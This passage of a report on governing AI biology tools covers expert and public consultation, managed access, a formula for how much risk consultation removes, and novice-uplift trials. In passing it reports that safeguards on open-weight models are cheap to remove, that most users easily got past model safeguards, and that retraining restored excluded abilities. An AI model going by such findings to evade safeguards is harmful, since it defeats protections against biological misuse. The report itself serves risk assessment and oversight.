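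The AlphaFold 3 example is weaker than it looks, because the company gave a commercial reason for that restriction. AlphaMissense better fits the charge that safety was a pretext, because the company did cite safety in that case. But the scientists' doubts are not evidence that the reason was false, and a company can have both a real safety concern and a commercial interest in the same restriction.

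Companies can reply that some of the evidence is unsafe to publish. The protein designers accepted this in their 2024 statement. They warned that red-teaming could create "roadmaps for misuse" and said developers should disclose serious unresolved risks "to appropriate audiences". They also agreed that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an "unjustified excuse to limit open science". So they accept some secrecy, and the disagreement is over how much evidence to withhold and who gets to see it.

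Limiting access to a model or restricting its training data can make it harder for outsiders to see what the model can do. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) notes that this could complicate decisions about how to govern it. If only the company can examine the model, scientists have to rely on the company's account of both the danger and the safeguards.

A developer could answer much of the criticism without publishing anything hazardous. It could describe the feared harm in general terms, say whether the concern is about beginners or experienced scientists, and, if the restriction also protects its business, say so. It could also state what would end the restriction, such as the release of an equally capable open model or better screening of DNA orders. It would then have to explain itself if it kept the restriction after that happened.

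For the hazardous part, the developer could show the full evidence to a few reviewers whom it doesn't pay and let them publish whether they agree. Curtis and colleagues suggest borrowing preregistration from science, where researchers commit to a plan before they see any results. Before testing a model, a developer could file its planned tests and its threshold for restricting the model with a third party. The developer would then find it much harder to search the results for a reason to keep a profitable model private. People who oppose all restrictions would still be unhappy, but scientists who mainly doubt companies' honesty would have something to check.

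### Expert forums

NTI, which wrote the managed-access framework, also convenes the AIxBio Global Forum. More than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers attended its first meeting in 2024, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. Participants said there was no global platform for sharing practices on AI and biology, and they wanted to include countries without advanced AI. One said the benefits would take investment but "the risks will come for free", NTI reported. The forum has since set up expert working groups and helped produce NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*.

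A forum like this can compare practices across countries as no single developer can. But it consults specialists, and it discusses the field rather than the release of a particular tool. Curtis and colleagues warn that non-profits working between science and security policy may not represent active researchers, who often lack the time, money or interest to take part. The same organisations are also involved in several of these efforts. Sentinel Bio, for example, helped draft the 2024 commitments, commissioned Epoch AI's database and works with CEPI on its safeguards. A small, committed group can get a lot done, but several reports from the same group are not independent evidence that the wider field agrees.

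### CEPI's consultations in 2025 and 2026

CEPI is consulting more widely than most developers about its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a planned AI platform for developing vaccines. It aims to deliver a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, according to Wahome's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*. It would combine data and tools for everything from disease surveillance to regulatory applications, and AI agents would carry out some of the steps. Its users would include researchers, public-health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world.

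CEPI plans to manage access in tiers, with stricter checks for riskier data and tools. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, say the main difficulty is giving access to every responsible user, wherever they work. A platform open only to well-known institutions would be least useful to some of the countries where an outbreak might start.

International experts discussed this problem at a technical meeting in November 2025. It came up again on 3 and 4 March 2026 at a Nairobi workshop on the platform and other AI tools for pandemics, held by CEPI and the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa. Participants stressed that decisions about whom to trust should depend on local circumstances and be consistent with equitable access. They also wanted representative and transparent bodies to oversee those decisions. Carter and Olsen don't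 say which points came from which meeting.

They also don't credit either meeting with a specific change to the access rules. They say CEPI has used outside advice to refine its approach and is still developing the platform's governance. The consultations may have influenced the draft rules, but outsiders can't compare versions from before November and after March. CEPI could fix this by publishing the requests made at each meeting, along with its responses.

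The participants' advice will also be hard to turn into rules. CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance, whereas participants wanted decisions to take account of context. Requiring every user to have a list of publications would be objective, but it could exclude an experienced technician at a national public-health laboratory. Letting officials decide case by case would admit the technician but make favouritism harder to detect. One solution is to specify what applicants must prove and accept several kinds of proof, including confirmation from a health ministry or a regional body.

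CEPI is consulting people early enough that they can still affect who gets access and who hears appeals, since technical development of the platform is only beginning. It is also working with RAND on misuse scenarios, so it isn't relying on the same meetings to judge both danger and fairness. But a regional office represents the public only indirectly, and Carter and Olsen describe no session for patients or for ordinary residents of countries at high risk of an outbreak.

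### Has a citizens' panel ever judged a release?

There seems to be no published case of a developer or government asking a citizens' panel whether to release an AI biology tool. The closest precedent is a British dialogue on synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to make useful products. Two research councils commissioned it in 2009, and its workshops involved 160 members of the public and 41 experts, according to Participedia. The councils wanted future policy to reflect the public's concerns and hopes. An account from one of the councils (Middleton, 2014, *BBSRC*) lists bioterrorism and the control of new technologies among the issues that made the subject controversial.

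That dialogue was about a field of research rather than a product awaiting approval. The same council's *Public dialogue* page lists later dialogues on genome editing in farm animals and on ultra-processed foods. So public bodies know how to run dialogues on technical subjects, and a funder of biology models could commission one.

A panel could not judge whether a model gives an attacker significant help, whether a filter works or whether a proposed virus would be viable. Those questions need specialists, and some of the evidence would be too dangerous to show to 160 people. If the experts disagreed, the panel would have no good way to decide who was right. Whoever wrote the briefing could also sway the panel, so experts with different views should prepare it together.

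Members of the public are better placed to judge what matters most once experts have given their estimates. Suppose leaving human viruses out of a model's training data would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe but delay some vaccines by a year. Biologists can estimate both effects, and a public panel could judge whether the lower risk is worth the delay. A panel could also discuss whether a company should control access to a tool developed with public money, or what reasons it owes people it turns away. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *To have trustworthy innovation you must involve the public*, argues that engineering biology involves trade-offs like these, and that a diverse public needs time to consider them.

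The panel would have to meet early. A commentary from the University of Cambridge argues that asking people whether they would be comfortable with a finished product "only scratch[es] the surface", and that citizens should take part in the earliest stages. If a panel took months to reach a conclusion about one AI biology model, a newer one might already have replaced it. The panel would do better to consider a type of tool, such as models that redesign viruses for gene therapy, and recommend principles that developers could apply to each release.

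One national panel could not decide for everyone, because anyone in the world can download open weights and a pandemic would cross borders. People in a country with few vaccine factories might reasonably accept more risk in return for better tools, or they might accept less because their hospitals would struggle with an outbreak. A fair process would need panels in several countries, and someone would still have to decide what to do if the panels disagreed.

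## How can one tell whether consultation reduced risk?

Nobody can observe directly whether consulting experts made misuse less likely, because the attacks it might prevent are very rare. An outsider can still break the process into steps, ask how likely each step was to work and look for evidence. Little evidence is available, partly because much of it would have to come from records that developers don't keep or don't publish. Some of what exists suggests that experts judge AI's effects on biology less reliably than a developer might assume.

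### Why the absence of an attack proves little

The absence of attacks using a developer's AI tool is weak evidence that consultation reduced risk, because there would probably have been none anyway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. Even if AI has raised the risk that much, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 86%, compared with 97% at the lower rate, so ten quiet years would be likely either way. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower rate by twenty to one.

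GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives figures of the same order. It estimates, with high uncertainty, that more capable AI might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both estimates cover every tool in the world. A single protein model accounts for a tiny part of the total, so the absence of incidents involving it is even weaker evidence that consultation reduced risk.

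There is also no comparison group. Google DeepMind consulted before releasing AlphaFold 3, and nobody can observe how the same release would have gone without the consultation. Comparing tools whose developers took advice with tools whose developers didn't would be misleading, because developers are more likely to seek advice about tools that worry them. Those tools could have a worse record even if every consultation helped.

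Developers often report how many experts they consulted, but that number doesn't measure the effect of the consultation. Hours of testing and numbers of meetings don't measure it either. Google DeepMind is known to have consulted only one outside expert about AlphaMissense, yet that is the model it restricted for safety.

### A chain of four terms

For a consultation to reduce risk, advisers must notice a real hazard, the developer must act on the warning, and the action must remove some danger that other tools don't then restore. Multiplying these gives the share of a tool's added risk that the consultation removes:

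share removed = d × a × e × (1 − r)

The values below are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | Popular tool | Niche tool |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| d | Chance that consultation detects a real hazard | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a | Chance that the developer then acts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e | Share of the risk that the action removes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| r | Share of that reduction that substitute tools undo | 0.6 | 0.1 |
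| | **Share of added risk removed** | **0.084** | **0.189** |

For the popular tool, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084, so the consultation removes about 8% of the added risk. The product is small because each step reduces it, even though none of the four values looks especially low. If few people want to build a substitute and r is only 0.1, the same consultation removes about 19%.

Better advisers could not make up that difference. Even if the popular tool's panel detected every hazard (d = 1), the share removed would be only 0.14. A developer in that position would do better to look for an action that attackers can't easily get around by switching tools, or to help improve the screening of DNA orders, which applies whichever tool an attacker used.

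Two of the terms are easy to overestimate. The value of d should include only hazards that the developer would have missed without the consultation. A team that already planned to exclude viral data gains nothing from an adviser who recommends it. The value of r should count only substitutes that appear later. Existing tools have already lowered the added risk that the calculation starts with, so counting them again would make consultation look less useful than it is.

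### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures only the reduction in risk, not the downsides of consultation. If advice delays a vaccine design tool by six months, patients may be worse off even though the risk of misuse fell. A developer also has to consult about many harmless tools to find the few dangerous ones, so users of the harmless tools have to wait as well.

False reassurance is a more serious omission, because it means a consultation can increase risk. Suppose the panel for the popular tool misses a hazard, as it does 40% of the time, and the developer drops some precautions as a result, raising the tool's added risk by a fifth. If substitutes dilute that increase as much as they dilute a reduction, false reassurance adds back 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.032 of the risk, and the net share removed falls from 0.084 to 0.052. If dropping the precautions raised the risk by a little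 more than half, the consultation would have no net benefit.

The percentage of hazards fixed can also overstate how much risk was reduced. For example, a developer might detect and fix 81% of obvious hazards but only 1% of subtle ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it has fixed 41% of all hazards. But if the subtle hazards account for 90% of the danger, it has dealt with only 9% of the danger.

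The result is a percentage reduction, which is meaningful only if the size of the original risk is known. Removing 8% of a serious risk could justify months of work, much more than might be justified to remove 19% of a negligible one.

### Do experts foresee what AI can do?

The value of consulting experts depends largely on how well they judge AI. Researchers have tested that judgment by asking for predictions they could check. For its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

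One survey question was about when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, written with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Most participants expected a match after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had achieved it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The same model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

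The experts expected this ability to raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, so they made a serious mistake in thinking it was at least five years away. A panel that made the same mistake about a biology tool might recommend a safeguard for the next version when the current one already needed it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that scientists use to deliver gene therapies. A random half had only the internet. The rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and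 OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

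In a later analysis, the team pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with models also got further through almost all the intermediate steps. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices enormously in the laboratory, but weak evidence that they did not help at all.

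The trial also provided a check on the experts' predictions. Hong and colleagues had consulted specialists and run a pilot, but most of the work still proved harder for novices than the specialists or the pilot had led them to expect. The exception was growing human cells, which the team had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the participants without models succeeded at it.

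Another group at the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
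| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the furthest off, although they know the work best, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 of them, so the gap between the groups is too uncertain to justify consulting superforecasters in place of virologists. A developer could reasonably include one or two people who are skilled at estimating probabilities.

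These results show that experts underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a test, but overestimated what novices would achieve in a laboratory with such models. The first error makes advisers miss hazards, and the second leads to false alarms and needless restrictions.

However, predicting the future is harder than examining a tool that already exists, because a red-teamer with a working model can see what it does instead of guessing. These studies are therefore a better guide to interviews than to expert testing.

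### Why computer-based tests gave a different answer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be an odds ratio; the accuracies themselves differ by a factor of about 3.5. Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered.

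This effect may have been so much larger than the one in the laboratory because the tasks were different. People in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain the gap. A computer-based problem ends with an answer, which a model can often supply, and the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. In the laboratory, somebody has to handle the cells and notice when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching it.

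Bad advice also contributed to the result. The models frequently gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice had little chance of noticing. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and concluded that missing hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial less reassuring, because better models remove the barrier of wrong advice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals already risk relying too much on laboratory inexperience to stop attackers.

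However, models made no real difference on one long virology problem in the computer-based study, where people with them scored 53% and people without them 58%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, so people did not need to find it, a task models are good at. The organisers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result deserves less weight than the rest.

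The two headline numbers measure different things, and Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly. They want future studies to report separately on finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. Separate results would also help advisers, because a tool may greatly improve one of these without affecting the others.

Both studies tested novices with general-purpose models. Someone who misused a specialised protein design tool would more likely be a trained scientist, and neither study included any. An adviser can therefore learn a good deal from them about the risks of a research assistant for biologists, but little about those of a genome model.

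### Is the evidence on biological risk mature enough?

Some researchers think the field has reached strong conclusions on weak evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on whether language models help people plan attacks and whether specialised tools help them design harmful agents. It found that the studies were new, often speculative, and limited in method or transparency. The earliest study of attack planning had no comparison group using only the internet, and one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four such studies the paper listed. The paper concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, and called for controlled tests and for analysis of the whole chain from intention to the release of a harmful agent.

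Several of these authors worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in the conclusion, but the faults they listed were real. Later work has corrected some of them. The laboratory trial had a proper control group, registered its main measure of success before participants began, and tested whether people could carry out laboratory work as well as plan it. A University of Virginia commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), calls the two novice studies the most rigorous attempts so far to move the subject from theory to evidence.

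No one has yet done the requested whole-chain analysis. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a whole project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk" and that researchers rely on snapshots. Specialised biology tools have had even less testing with human users, though Peppin and colleagues wanted them to get more attention.

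The review's criticism of method has held up better than its reassurance. Four months after the review appeared, o3 matched the virologists on their own test. Because the evidence is immature, a developer's adviser can't look up whether a new tool is dangerous. The adviser has to extrapolate from other tools and other users, and an honest one will often give a wide range for the risk.

### Does the developer act, and does the action help?

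There is almost no public evidence for estimating *a*, the chance that a developer acts on a warning. OpenAI fixed the faults behind all seven of the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on ChatGPT agent, which suggests that *a* is high when a tester can demonstrate the problem and fixing it doesn't spoil the product. It may be much lower when an adviser recommends withholding a model. Developers also have a reason to publicise the advice they took and keep quiet about the advice they rejected, so the known cases probably make *a* look higher than it is.

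The novice trial had an advisory board with unusual authority. Its experts in virology, biosecurity and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the results, then authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues don't report whether the board asked for anything to be removed, so even in this case readers can't tell what the consultation changed.

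There is more evidence on e, the share of risk that an action removes, but it conflicts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was then 1.25%, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove nearly 90% of the increase. But no single developer could adopt them all, since they span whole industries, and the estimate comes from the same experts who misjudged the timing of AI's progress on the virology test.

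Safeguards looked much weaker in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure doesn't measure how much risk the safeguards removed, since the companies may have been happy for a model to answer many of the questions. For open-weight language models, Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards was cheap and fairly easy. If a panel's only recommendation for such a model is to train it to refuse dangerous requests, e may be close to zero against a capable attacker.

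Other actions also have weaknesses. Chan and colleagues recount that further training restored some of the ability that Evo 2's developers had left out, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures on vetted users that would show what managed access achieves. The value of e therefore depends heavily on which safeguard the developer chooses, so advisers should recommend a specific one and say how to test it. The simplest test is to run the same misuse evaluation on the tool with and without the safeguard.

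### How quickly do substitutes undo a restriction?

The value of r is close to zero when a developer first restricts a tool and rises as other teams release similar ones. Open reproductions of AlphaFold 3 began to appear within about six months. If a restriction would otherwise have been useful for five years, a full substitute after six months removes 90% of the benefit. With the other values from the worked example, the share of risk removed is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, or about 2%.

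Substitutes are probably arriving faster than before. Developers released almost as many biology tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents could also weaken safeguards that rely on restricting individual tools.

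A developer can roughly estimate r before release by asking two or three competent groups how long they would need to build an equivalent tool from the published paper. If they say a few months, the panel should discuss how to use that time. A restriction would be worth much more for a tool that depends on unpublished laboratory data.

### Checks a developer could run

To start judging whether consultation worked, a developer can write down its planned release before consulting anyone. The record should include the form of access, any excluded data and the intended date, and a third party should hold a copy. Comparing the plan with the actual release shows whether anything changed. If nothing did, the advisers either agreed with the plan or failed to influence it. A developer could record a reckless plan just to take credit for dropping it, so the third party should ask why the developer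 considered it.

The novice trial shows why such a record is useful. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core tasks as their main measure, so readers can see that the main result was negative and that the estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement came from a later analysis. There was also an earlier standard for success on one task, so readers can see that the team lowered it after the study ended, but before learning who had been in which group.

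The developer should also log each recommendation with its response and reasons. This gives a direct estimate of *a*. If the developer adopted 10 of 20 recommendations, *a* is 0.5 on a simple count. A reader of the log could also see whether those 10 were only wording changes while the developer rejected the two that mattered. Somebody other than the developer should therefore grade the recommendations by importance, preferably before the developer responds.

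Publishing dissenting views shows readers how much the experts agreed on a conclusion. Among the forecasters that Parry and colleagues surveyed, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. But a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. A developer that reported only that "experts considered the risk to be low" would have hidden this disagreement.

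To measure d, the developer can plant known faults and count how many the reviewers find. The faults should be harmless and easy to remove before release, such as a wrong score in a safety report or missing entries in a list of blocked sequences. The developer should tell reviewers that it has planted faults, but not where. If they find six out of ten, the best estimate of d is 0.6, although with so few faults d could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The estimate will probably be too high, because the developer can only plant faults it has already thought of. Still, if a panel finds only two out of ten, the developer has good reason not to rely on its approval.

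A second, independent panel can help estimate how many hazards have been missed, including ones the developer hasn't thought of. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first panel raises 12 valid concerns and the second raises ten, including six of the same ones. The first panel found six of the second's ten, which suggests it catches about 60% of all concerns. If its 12 concerns are 60% of the total, there are roughly 20. The two panels have found 16 between them, which leaves about four unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by checking how many animals in a new catch already carry a mark.

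This works only if the panels are independent. Two groups of virologists with similar training will tend to miss the same things, which makes both look better than they are. The panels should also report before seeing each other's work. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasts of outbreak risk moved closer together after people saw the trial's result and one another's predictions. Some of that was presumably learning, but some may have been imitation.

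A review after a year can test the advisers' predictions. Reviewers should examine whether anyone found a hazard that the panel had missed, how soon a substitute appeared, and how many legitimate scientists the restrictions turned away or delayed, rather than whether an attack occurred. Advisers can make this easier by giving dated predictions with probabilities at the start, as the forecasters did. The review comes too late to recall open weights, but the developer can use it to loosen restrictions that achieved nothing and to decide whose advice to seek for the next model.

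These checks vary a lot in how much time they take. A university laboratory could write down its plan and start a log in an afternoon. Planting faults and convening a second panel take weeks of work from experts who are in short supply, so they make sense mainly for tools with a function that already worries someone. A funder or a shared platform could organise them for several laboratories at once.
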